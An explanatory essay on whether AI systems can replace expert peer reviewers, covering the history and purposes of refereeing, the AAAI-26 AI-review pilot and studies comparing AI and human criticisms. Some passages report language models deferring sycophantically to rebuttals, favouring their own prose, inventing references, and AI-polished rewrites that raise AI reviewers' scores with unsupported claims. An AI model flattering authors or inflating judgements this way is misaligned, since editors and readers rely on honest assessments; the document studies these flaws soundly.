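# Can AI replace expert peer reviewers, and what is peer review for?

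## How peer review works and where it came from

Peer review is the assessment of research by other researchers in the same field, usually before publication. A journal or conference sends a submitted manuscript to a few people who know the subject. Each reviewer, usually unpaid, writes a report on what the work claims, what is wrong with it and what would improve it. Most reviews also recommend accepting the paper, asking for revisions or rejecting it. Universities and funders give peer-reviewed papers far more weight than unreviewed ones.

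Reviews are now also written by AI reviewers, which are language models, or programs built around them, that read a manuscript and assess it. At AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the organisers attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first such trial across a whole conference. Whether AI reviewers could replace experts depends on how good their reviews are and on what the reviews are for. Referees have done several jobs over the past three centuries, and a system might do one of them very well and another badly.

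### One manuscript, from submission to decision

Suppose a team of materials scientists carefully measures how fast one laboratory glue weakens in damp air and sends the paper to a journal. An editor reads it first. Editors return many papers without consulting anyone, because they judge the topic to be outside the journal's scope or the contribution too slight. They call this a desk rejection.

If the glue paper isn't rejected at this stage, the editor looks for two or three reviewers with the right expertise and no stake in the result. Finding them has become harder. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites a study of five Elsevier journals, where researchers accepted 43.6% of review invitations in 2010 and 30.9% in 2017. Those who agree usually work alone, without knowing who the other reviewers are. In most of the sciences, reviewers see the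 authors' names but the authors never learn theirs. Under double-blind review, the reviewers don't know who the authors are either.

Each reviewer returns comments for the authors, a recommendation, and sometimes a confidential note to the editor. The editor weighs the reports against one another and against their own reading of the paper. If two reports contradict each other, the editor may side with one or bring in another reviewer. If the paper is promising, the editor usually asks for revisions. The authors then change the manuscript, answer the comments point by point, argue where they think a reviewer is mistaken, and resubmit the paper, which often goes back to the same reviewers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report typical delays of 9 to 18 months between submission and publication, depending on the field.

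Reviewers give advice, and the editor decides whether to publish the paper. Editors follow the advice more often than not, but they don't have to. This report calls the power to make that decision "decision authority", regardless of who gave the advice.

Computer scientists publish much of their work through conferences, which review papers on a fixed schedule. Everyone submits by the same deadline, the organisers assign thousands of papers to reviewers at once, authors get a short window to reply, and each paper is then accepted or rejected. There is generally no long cycle of revision; authors revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. AAAI gave its first-phase reviewers from 12 August to 1 September 2025 and notified authors whose papers were rejected at that stage on 15 September. The remaining papers went into a second phase with additional human reviews, a reply from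 the authors and a discussion among the committee.

At AAAI-26, senior committee members and area chairs oversaw the reviewers. They read the reviews, recommended outcomes and made standards more consistent across their batch of papers. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, also has area chairs who supervise several reviewers and recommend acceptance or rejection. One area chair reports in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that they handled 16 papers and recommended one for acceptance. AAAI-26 added AI reviews, but humans still made all the decisions, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

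Journal editors choose reviewers and invite them, while large conferences require some of their own authors to review. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, programme chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain that every submission must nominate a qualified reviewer, anyone submitting four or more papers must serve in some role, and reviewers who neglect their duties may lose all of their own submissions.

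### How refereeing acquired its purposes

Henry Oldenburg founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in London in 1665 with the Royal Society's approval, but he had no system of referees. He sought contributions from his many correspondents and printed what he thought fit. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, considers the popular story that he invented peer review mostly wrong and traces it to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton.

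Systematic vetting began with learned societies that feared embarrassment. In 1751 John Hill, an apothecary and actor who had failed to win election to the Royal Society, published a survey mocking the *Transactions*, especially a 1703 paper on catching waterfowl in Ceylon by wading in up to the neck with a clay pot over one's head. Moxham and Fyfe (2017) recount in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965* that the Society responded the next year by taking over the journal and setting up a Committee of Papers. Its members voted on each contribution by secret ballot, without discussion and based on an abstract. The committee protected the Society's reputation but did not vouch for the science. From 1752 until 1957, every part of the *Transactions* carried a notice leaving the certainty of the facts to the authors.

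Written reports became routine in the 1830s, after critics inside the Society complained that a committee of 21 could not judge increasingly specialised work. In 1831 William Whewell, a polymath and fellow, proposed that two fellows write and sign a report on each paper, for publication. He and the mathematician John Lubbock reviewed the first paper, disagreed vehemently about it and struggled to draft a report that both would sign. The Society soon replaced joint, public reports with confidential ones.

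Once the reports existed, the Society found more uses for them. By the 1850s the *Transactions* printed only about 30% of the papers the Society received, and referees justified their choices by scope, originality and significance. From 1840, a fellow with a paper in the *Transactions* could claim a discount on life membership, because the Society took the paper as proof of scientific merit. George Gabriel Stokes, the Society's secretary from 1854 to 1885, regularly passed referees' remarks on to authors so that they could improve their papers. When printing costs rose sharply in the 1890s, the Society also asked referees which illustrations it could drop.

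Referees came to be seen as responsible for the scientific literature as a whole late in the nineteenth century. Baldwin quotes the physiologist Michael Foster complaining of "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science", and she finds that scientists of his time began to think of the referee as a gatekeeper rather than an adviser, as earlier generations had. Referees sometimes rejected the wrong paper. In 1845 the Royal Society's referees turned down a manuscript in which John Waterston anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases. It stayed in the archive until Lord Rayleigh had it printed in 1892. Rayleigh took the episode as a sign that learned societies were a poor outlet for speculative work by unknown authors.

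Moxham and Fyfe draw on the archive of one society, and they do not claim that modern peer review began there alone. Many good journals did not use referees. *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine* relied on their editorial staff well into the twentieth century, and the French Académie des Sciences chose not to seek outside reports for its *Comptes rendus* so that it could publish quickly. Albert Einstein was used to publishing without referees. When the editor of the American journal *Physical Review* sent him a referee's report in 1936, he replied that he had not authorised anyone to show his manuscript to specialists, and took the paper elsewhere. In Baldwin's judgement, whether a journal used referees was a logistical choice and did not indicate how rigorous it was.

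After the Second World War, journals received more papers than their editors could handle. The editorial board of *Science*, which had refereed everything itself, complained in the 1950s about having to handle hundreds of technical papers and started sending them to outside referees. Workload explains why refereeing spread, but not why it became a mark of legitimacy, which Baldwin attributes to politics. American federal spending on research grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and by the 1970s members of Congress were attacking individual grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), including one for a study of stress in rats and monkeys. Representative John Conlan accused NSF staff of ignoring referees whenever they liked, and demanded that the agency publish the reports with the referees' names. At hearings in July 1975, nearly every witness defended peer review as a crucial part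 of science. The NSF agreed to give referees' opinions more weight, and it kept control of its grants.

The name for refereeing changed in the same years. "Peer review" first described American physicians assessing one another, but by the 1970s Americans used it for refereeing at journals and funding bodies. Baldwin observes that the new term implied that only an author's expert peers were fit to judge the work. That implication was convenient for scientists when legislators wanted a say.

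Her explanation does not cover every case. *Nature* made refereeing standard in 1973, two years before the hearings, because its new editor wanted to put the journal above suspicion of cronyism. *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, fits her explanation better. As late as 1989 its editors protested that Americans asked too much of peer review and that "reviewers are advisers not decision makers", but they used more and more referees because they feared losing American authors and readers.

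### Four accounts of what review is for

Moxham and Fyfe warn against assuming that refereeing has always served the same purpose just because it has lasted so long. Protecting a society's reputation and saving money on illustrations are now rarely discussed as reasons for it. Four purposes remain, and people who argue about peer review tend to have one of them in mind.

- **Quality control:** review exists to find errors before work enters the literature.
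- **Feedback:** review exists to help authors improve their work.
- **Filtering:** review exists to select what deserves limited space and attention.
- **Credentialing:** review exists to certify papers and their authors to employers, funders and the public.

The glue paper shows how far these purposes can diverge. Its measurements and statistics are right and its conclusion doesn't go beyond the data, so it easily passes quality control. A selective journal would still reject it, because hardly anyone needs to know how this particular glue behaves in damp air. A reviewer who cared about feedback might suggest testing the adhesives that engineers actually use in humid climates, which would help the team's next paper much more than this one. The paper's value as a credential depends on which journal accepts it, because a hiring committee learns more from publication in a journal that rejects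 nine papers in ten than in one that prints everything sound.

An AI reviewer that could confirm every number in the glue paper would finish the first job without helping the editor decide whether to publish the paper. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who favour supervised use of AI in reviewing, concede that although peer review falls well short of its ideals, its social functions are hard to replace outright. They also note that publication decisions affect hiring, promotion and grants, whether or not the reviewers had careers in mind.

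### What reviewing costs

Much of the interest in AI reviewers comes from a shortage of human ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an estimate by Aczel and colleagues (2021) that researchers spent well over 100 million hours on reviewing in 2020, and that the American share of that time was worth more than US$1.5 billion in wages. Almost all of this work is unpaid, and it is unevenly shared. In data from Publons, a service that records reviewing work, about 10% of reviewers wrote around half of the reviews.

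The strain is most visible at the AI conferences. AAAI-26 had more than 30,000 initial submissions, including abstracts registered before the full-paper deadline, up from roughly 15,000 the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 different authors. Of these, 22,977 followed the submission rules and went to full review. Each needed two human reviews in the first phase, for a total of about 46,000 in three weeks. The organisers assembled a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous year's.

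ICML (2026) counted 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552 of them, about 27%. The organisers' count is safer than the figure of over 33,000 that also circulates, for instance in Recht (2026), *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. Submissions had doubled in a year. An official email quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* gives 12,107 for 2025, with almost the same acceptance rate.

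Recht recalls that programme committees in computer science were once small groups who met in person and discussed every paper. A committee of 28,000 cannot work like that or consist only of experienced people. Su and Su, ICML's integrity chairs, say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. Language models add to that number. The ICML chairs complain of authors who submit many small variations on one theme, which generative AI makes easier. Reviewers also use language models, sometimes against the rules. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* rejecting 497 papers over reviewers' forbidden use of language models.

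### How AI reviewers are built

The simplest AI reviewer is a single language model with a prompt. Verma and collaborators gave six OpenAI models 137 anonymised manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, one at a time, with instructions taken from the conference's reviewer guidelines. Each model wrote three independent reviews of every manuscript and scored it from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as originality and impact. Anyone with access to a chatbot can set up a similar reviewer in a few minutes. But the model has only the manuscript and whatever it retained from training, so it cannot check whether a cited paper exists, and it may invent one.

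An agent is a model that can use tools. During a review, it can search a literature database, open a cited paper or run code, then use the result to choose its next step. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect access to such tools to reduce invented references considerably. They also note that much of the published evidence on AI reviewing comes from simpler set-ups with now obsolete models. Some designs divide the work among several agents, such as one for each discipline a paper involves.

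A pipeline fixes the order of the work in advance and gives the model a narrower task at each step. The AAAI-26 system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, is the best documented example. Biswas and colleagues built it this way because earlier studies, and their own experience, suggested that simply asking an off-the-shelf model for a review does not produce a good one. Their program first converted each PDF into plain text with markup, and passed both versions along. Five stages followed, looking for faults in:

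1. the paper's story, 
2. its presentation, 
3. its evaluations, 
4. its correctness, 
5. its significance. 

Each stage received the prompts and findings of earlier stages. In the evaluations and correctness stages, the model could run Python code to test the mathematics and code snippets. In the significance stage, it could search the web, with instructions to cite only published work from relevant venues.

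The program then compiled a draft review, checked it for unsupported claims and contradictions with the paper, and revised it. A separate automated check looked for problems such as reviews that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected what it flagged. All the reviews were ready in less than 24 hours and cost under a dollar per paper. Each contained a synopsis, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references, but by design no score or verdict.

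## What it means to match, exceed or replace a reviewer

Someone who calls an AI reviewer as good as a human may mean that it matches, exceeds or can replace one. A program matches a human on a task if, for example, it recalculates every number in the glue paper as reliably as a statistician would. If it also finds more of the paper's faults than the people the editor invited, it exceeds a comparator, meaning the human standard against which researchers measure a system. Even then, it can replace one of those people only if the journal could stop inviting that person without losing anything, including the criticisms that only that person would have made.

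Anyone who claims that AI exceeds human reviewers also has to specify which humans. The median reviewer may be easy to beat at a conference that has to recruit 28,000 people. "The best expert" can mean the best of the two or three people who agreed to review a paper, or the person who knows most about its subject, who may well have declined. A panel is usually harder to beat than any of its members, because the editor reads all the reports and one reviewer can catch what another missed.

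### Why agreement with human verdicts is a poor test

The easiest way to test an AI reviewer is to compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the same papers, but this can rank a less accurate system above a more accurate one. Suppose a conference judges 100 papers and gets 80 right. A system that judged every paper correctly would agree with the conference on only 80 papers, while one that copied the conference's verdicts would agree on all 100, despite being wrong about 20.

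Scores in between are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the conference is right about 80 of 100 papers, and a system agrees with it on 90. The system is right about 90 papers if the conference was wrong about all ten on which they differ, but only 70 if the conference was right about those ten. A second committee that was as accurate as the first, but made its mistakes independently, would agree with it on about 68 papers, 64 that both got right and 4 that both got wrong.

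*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations. The researchers gave one language model, gpt-oss-120b, several personas, including a theorist who wanted formal rigour, an empiricist who concentrated on experiments, a permissive reviewer and a critical one. One agent summarised the related literature and another wrote a rebuttal for the authors. A "metareviewer" agent then read the whole record, checked the reviewers' claims against the manuscript and reached a verdict. The researchers treated the conference's own decisions as the ground truth, meaning the independent standard of what is right about a paper.

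Whether the system exceeded the average human reviewer depends on the task. When deciding whether to accept or reject, the best metareviewer matched the conference's decision on 81.8% of the papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer and 92.4% for the top 1% of human reviewers. Single personas did worse. The theorist matched 71.9% of the decisions and the permissive persona 46.8%, which is below the 54.5% that rejecting every paper in this sample would have scored. When sorting papers into five outcomes, from oral presentation to desk rejection, the metareviewer matched the conference's decision 52.5% of the time and the average human reviewer 37.6%.

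If ICLR's decisions were right 80% of the time, as in the example, a system with 81.8% agreement could be right about 62% to 98% of the papers, and the average human about 64% to 96%. The two-point gap in agreement is therefore almost no evidence of who judged better. The test also favours the humans, since ICLR's area chairs read the human reviews before deciding. The rejections also included 500 papers that their authors had withdrawn.

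An AI reviewer can agree with the final decision on a paper while disagreeing with every human reviewer. In one case from the study, all the human reviewers gave a paper positive scores, but the area chair rejected it over doubts about the method's robustness. Some of the AI personas also rejected it, for similar reasons.

Comparing the personas' decisions with and without a rebuttal is easier to interpret. When they read a rebuttal, the personas accepted more papers that ICLR had rejected, and the theorist's score on a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections fell from 71.9 to 63.6. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to defer to the people they interact with. Another agent had written the rebuttals and had no new experiments to report, so the rebuttals gave little reason to change a decision.

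### What else could serve as ground truth

Researchers can plant errors in a manuscript and count how many each reviewer finds. They know exactly which errors they planted, but a reviewer gets no credit for noticing a real fault that nobody planted, or for seeing that the research question wasn't worth asking. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks a recent study of errors planted in clinical trials has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

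Another standard is whether later events support the reviewer's judgment. If other laboratories repeat the glue experiment and get different numbers, a reviewer who doubted the original looks right. But nobody tries to replicate most papers, replication can take years, and a sound finding can fail to replicate by chance. Retractions are rare and often follow fraud that a reviewer could not have seen in the manuscript. Neither standard would have exposed the Royal Society's mistake about Waterston, because laboratories seldom test unpublished papers.

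In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language, but most of science has no equivalent check. A formal check shows whether the theorem follows from its premises, but not whether the formal statement means what the authors say in prose, or whether anyone needed the theorem.

Expert ratings are the most widely applicable, because specialists in any field can say whether a criticism is correct and whether it matters. But experts are also the people being tested, and they often disagree. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, where they say that no ground truth exists for the quality of a paper. That is plausible for a paper's overall merit, but less so for a single criticism, which may be plainly true or false.

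### When a language model is the judge

Expert ratings take a lot of time, so many studies ask a language model to judge the reviews. Sahu and colleagues had one compare reviews in pairs on qualities such as depth, clarity and helpfulness, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The AI metareviewer scored 1657, the top 1% of human reviewers 1316 and the average human 540. Under the Elo formula, the average human would lose almost every comparison with the metareviewer. These ratings put the metareviewer well above the top human reviewers, although the paper's abstract describes the AI reviews as still trailing the strongest experts.

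As precautions, the researchers removed the reviewers' identities, standardised the formatting and randomised the order. They also inspected 5% of the judgements by hand and disagreed with fewer than 3% of those. They conclude that people judge papers well but write less helpful reviews. But the judge may simply have preferred the way language models write, and removing names does not disguise that style.

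Baumann and colleagues tested a closely related weakness, using AI scores for papers rather than AI opinions of reviews. They gave a language model the source files of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, along with an AI review of each. The model rewrote the papers without new experiments, for about 25 cents a paper. AI reviewers then scored both versions. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the rewrite raised the score by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, with more hedges such as "may" and more emphatic words such as "robust". Some rewrites also changed the substance, mostly by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support.

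Reviewers built on GPT models tended to raise their scores more than the one built on Claude. Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference bias, the tendency of a language model to rate its own output more highly than other text. Both rewriting models were GPT models, so the experiment did not test whether Claude would also favour its own prose. Clearer writing may also deserve a slightly better score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, makes the general point that a higher score for the same science shows only that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation.

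A model that gives better marks after another model has polished the prose is a poor judge of whether humans or models write better reviews. Li raises this objection to a study by King and Worthington, who used ChatGPT as one judge. He also doubts that the former editors they consulted had read the papers closely enough.

### Forty-five scientists rate 2,960 criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had human specialists rate individual criticisms. The researchers considered verdicts on whole papers too unreliable to use as a benchmark, partly because separate committees at the NeurIPS conference had disagreed on about a quarter of the papers that both judged. Two reviews can also recommend the same outcome for entirely different reasons.

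The researchers collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. For each one, the publisher had released the referees' reports and the authors had posted the manuscript as it stood before review. The researchers split the reports into individual criticisms and added criticisms from three AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading models of late 2025. These agents could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for publishers' sites where they might have found the real reviews.

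Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating the 2,960 criticisms, each working on papers in their own field. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

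| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but its correct points were more often important. Its lead on the combined measure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated reviewer, and all three models beat the lowest-rated reviewer.

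The scientists' opinions of whole reviews were less favourable to the AI. They thought GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the best human on 48.6% of papers, and that each of the other models did so on fewer than a third. The length of the reviews may explain some of this. A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, but the top-rated humans' longer reviews gave authors more criticisms that passed (544 of 1,139, against 259 of 442, counting a criticism twice where two scientists rated it).

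The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and were told to leave out minor issues. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI, but it probably helped the AI's pass rate, since human reviewers also listed small corrections that could never score well on significance. GPT-5.2 gained most of its advantage on significance, the rating on which the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time about correctness but only 59.9% about significance.

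The rating sheets also labelled the AI reviews as AI, so prejudice for or against them could have affected the ratings. Every paper in the study was eventually published, so the study can't show how the AI reviewers would have handled the manuscripts that *Nature*'s journals rejected.

No human had raised about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. The scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct, and 48.1% passed all three tests, compared with 54.8% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made. Some came from checks that people tend to skip. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with the authors' code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long.

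The scientists' written comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that this material stays inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to release it. In another 46 comments, the scientists objected to demands as too harsh or beyond the paper's scope.

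In 37 comments, scientists reported that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript contained an equation and several lines of text correcting for it. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the agents summarising earlier material, and losing details, when they have read more than they can hold. Scientists also complained that the AI reviewers repeated one another, wrote vaguely or at too much length, and cited evidence that had appeared only after the manuscript.

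### PeerReview Bench and newer models

Kim and colleagues turned 78 of the papers into an automated benchmark called PeerReview Bench, to avoid repeating 469 hours of work for each new model. Precision is the share of a system's criticisms that an AI judge passes on all three tests. Recall is the share of the humans' best criticisms that the system also makes. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The last column below gives the share of each older model's criticisms that passed in the original study, where scientists were the judges.

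| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pass rate with scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 35.5 | 48.5 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4 | 37.7 | 44.1 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 | |

The newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored below their predecessors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the human criticisms. This is not clear evidence that they review worse, since a valid criticism that no human made does not raise recall. The limit of five criticisms also lowers recall, because the average paper has ten human criticisms to match. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms, it made about seven, and its recall rose to 42.3 and its F1 to 58.6.

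An F1 of 50 doesn't mean that an AI reviewer is half as good as a person, because the benchmark has no score for a human reviewer. In the original study, one human made only about 26% of the criticisms that another had made of the same paper, and a single AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a human had made.

The precision figures need more caution. GPT-5.2's precision was 60.0% when scientists judged it and 88.9% on the benchmark, while Gemini 3.0 Pro gained only three points. The models wrote new reviews for the benchmark, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a lenient AI judge would explain much of the difference. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with scientists about as often as scientists agreed with one another. But in an analysis of an AI judge's mistakes, 10 of the 13 criticisms it wrongly accepted as correct came from AI reviewers, who had written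 only 37% of the criticisms it rated. It also rejected a human reviewer's clumsily worded concern about sample size that both experts accepted. The researchers suspect that the judge treats technical detail as a sign that a criticism is correct.

### Better than each reviewer, worse than the panel

Suppose a manuscript has ten faults. Three human reviewers find four each, mostly different ones, and together they report nine. Three AI reviewers find six each, but nearly the same six, and together they report seven. Each AI reviewer finds more faults than any of the humans, but an editor who replaces the human panel with the AI panel learns of two fewer faults.

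The cause is correlated error, the tendency of several judges to make the same mistakes, which means that adding more judges helps little. It also affects verdicts. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If three copies of a system are each right 85% of the time but always err on the same papers, a majority vote is still right 85% of the time. Human reviewers' errors aren't fully independent either. If a famous laboratory impresses all three reviewers, voting won't correct for it.

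Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between reviewers of the same paper by pairing each criticism from one with each criticism from another. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans. Part of that gap arises because the AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human ones about nine. Two reviewers who share three criticisms match in 3 of 16 pairs (19%) if each wrote four, but in 3 of 81 (about 4%) if each wrote nine. The sevenfold difference therefore exaggerates how much more the AI reviewers repeat one another.

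The same researchers ran a simulation that gives a better idea of what authors would lose. They took 53 papers, each with three human and three AI reviews, assembled different kinds of panels, and counted the criticisms that only one panel member had raised.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by one member only | Raised by one member only and passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
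| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AI | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AI | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

When an AI reviewer replaced one of the three humans, the authors received no fewer useful, distinct criticisms and had less to read. Replacing all three humans cut the number by more than half, even though the AI reviewers came from three different companies. The last column leaves out any good criticism that two members both made. With those included, and repeats counted separately, the human panel still leads by 11.2 to 7.5. The limit of five criticisms works against the AI panel. Longer AI reviews might narrow the gap, but they would also have to raise different points. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the parts of the paper that 83% of the human criticisms addressed, but made only 46% of those criticisms.

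Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity of review texts at ICLR 2026 and found a similar pattern. AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did, and AI reviewers used stock questions on unrelated papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. Their measure responds to wording as well as content, so Kim's matching of individual criticisms is stronger evidence. But the scores followed the same pattern. Different AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores.

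Baumann and colleagues argue from this that human errors partly cancel out across a panel, while AI errors accumulate because the models share training data and biases. They add that, without a ground truth for paper quality, nobody can show that AI reviewers are less biased than people. But the same lack of ground truth prevents anyone from showing that the human panel is less biased. The evidence on lost criticisms does not depend on this argument, because scientists judged each criticism on its merits.

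Replacement also affects people outside the panel. Wang and colleagues note that helpful or human-like reviews do not show that a system is reliable or accountable, and that tests on a fixed set of papers can overstate reliability once authors learn what the system rewards. Baumann's 25-cent rewrites suggest that learning this could be cheap. Li is more concerned about the authors' workload. He describes reviewing a paper for which an AI had produced more than 30 bullet points, all of which the authors would have to answer. He found no study of how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle under realistic conditions. The AAAI-26 trial came closest in scale, but submitting authors did not have to answer the AI review point by point.

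## Quality control: finding errors

If peer review exists for quality control, its success depends only on whether reviewers catch the false or unsound claims in a manuscript without wrongly faulting the sound ones. This is the easiest of the four accounts of peer review to test, because researchers can plant errors in a manuscript and check whether reviewers find them.

### Recall and precision

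Recall is the share of a paper's errors that a reviewer reports, and precision is the share of the reviewer's criticisms that are correct. Suppose the glue paper contains ten errors. One reviewer makes eight criticisms, six of which identify errors, so recall is 60% and precision is 75%. A second reviewer makes 30 criticisms and identifies nine of the errors, so recall is 90% but precision is only 30%. The authors then have to work out which 21 criticisms to ignore.

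A reviewer can raise recall by criticising more, so a recall figure means little without a count of the mistaken criticisms. For sound papers, the useful measure is the false-alarm rate, how often a reviewer reports a fault where there is none.

### What human reviewers miss

In the 1990s the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, began to test its own reviewers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to about 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and they performed much like the others.

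In a later, larger trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues chose three published reports of randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to treatments by chance. They removed the authors' names and added nine major and five minor errors to each report. *BMJ* reviewers then read the reports one at a time, several months apart, and some received training after the first.

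In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the reports of 607 reviewers on three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

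The reviewers were best at noticing biased randomisation, where something other than chance influences who gets which treatment. This can ruin a trial, because the groups may differ before anyone is treated. Many reviewers who recommended rejection still did not mention it.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit was no longer clear six months after the training. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 3.14 for those given a self-study package and 2.96 for those who attended a one-day workshop. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, has since reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

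Whether reviewers like a result also affects what they notice. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and gave the same methods a higher score in the version with a positive result.

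Reviewers do no better at finding real faults than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

It is harder to say whether refereeing improves the literature overall. An earlier Cochrane review, by Jefferson and colleagues, covered 28 studies of editorial peer review. Two studies gave some support to checklists, but hiding authors' or reviewers' identities had no clear effect. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* summarises the review's conclusion as little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research. That conclusion mostly reflects a shortage of good studies, and doesn't show that journals would publish equally sound papers without referees.

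### Fifteen language models read the same papers

In October 2026, Brian and colleagues posted *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* on medRxiv, a server for medical papers not yet peer reviewed. The team, led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, gave the papers from the *BMJ* trial to 15 language models, none specially trained to review medical research.

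Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors and the human reviewers found 27%, according to the Polish technology site GeekWeek. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found between 66% and 89%. The weakest of the 15 models found more than half. The average review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes, depending on the model. The *BMJ* reviewers spent just under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

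The figure of 27% is slightly lower than the averages that Schroter and colleagues published, perhaps because it includes the minor errors. Two researchers counted the errors in the human reviews by hand. According to Gomenyuk (2026) in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, two language models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the AI reviews against a fixed answer key without being told which model had written them. Both judges are Anthropic models, like the winner, but checking whether a review mentions biased randomisation leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the better review. More lenient scoring might account for a few percentage points of the gap, but hardly for all 69.

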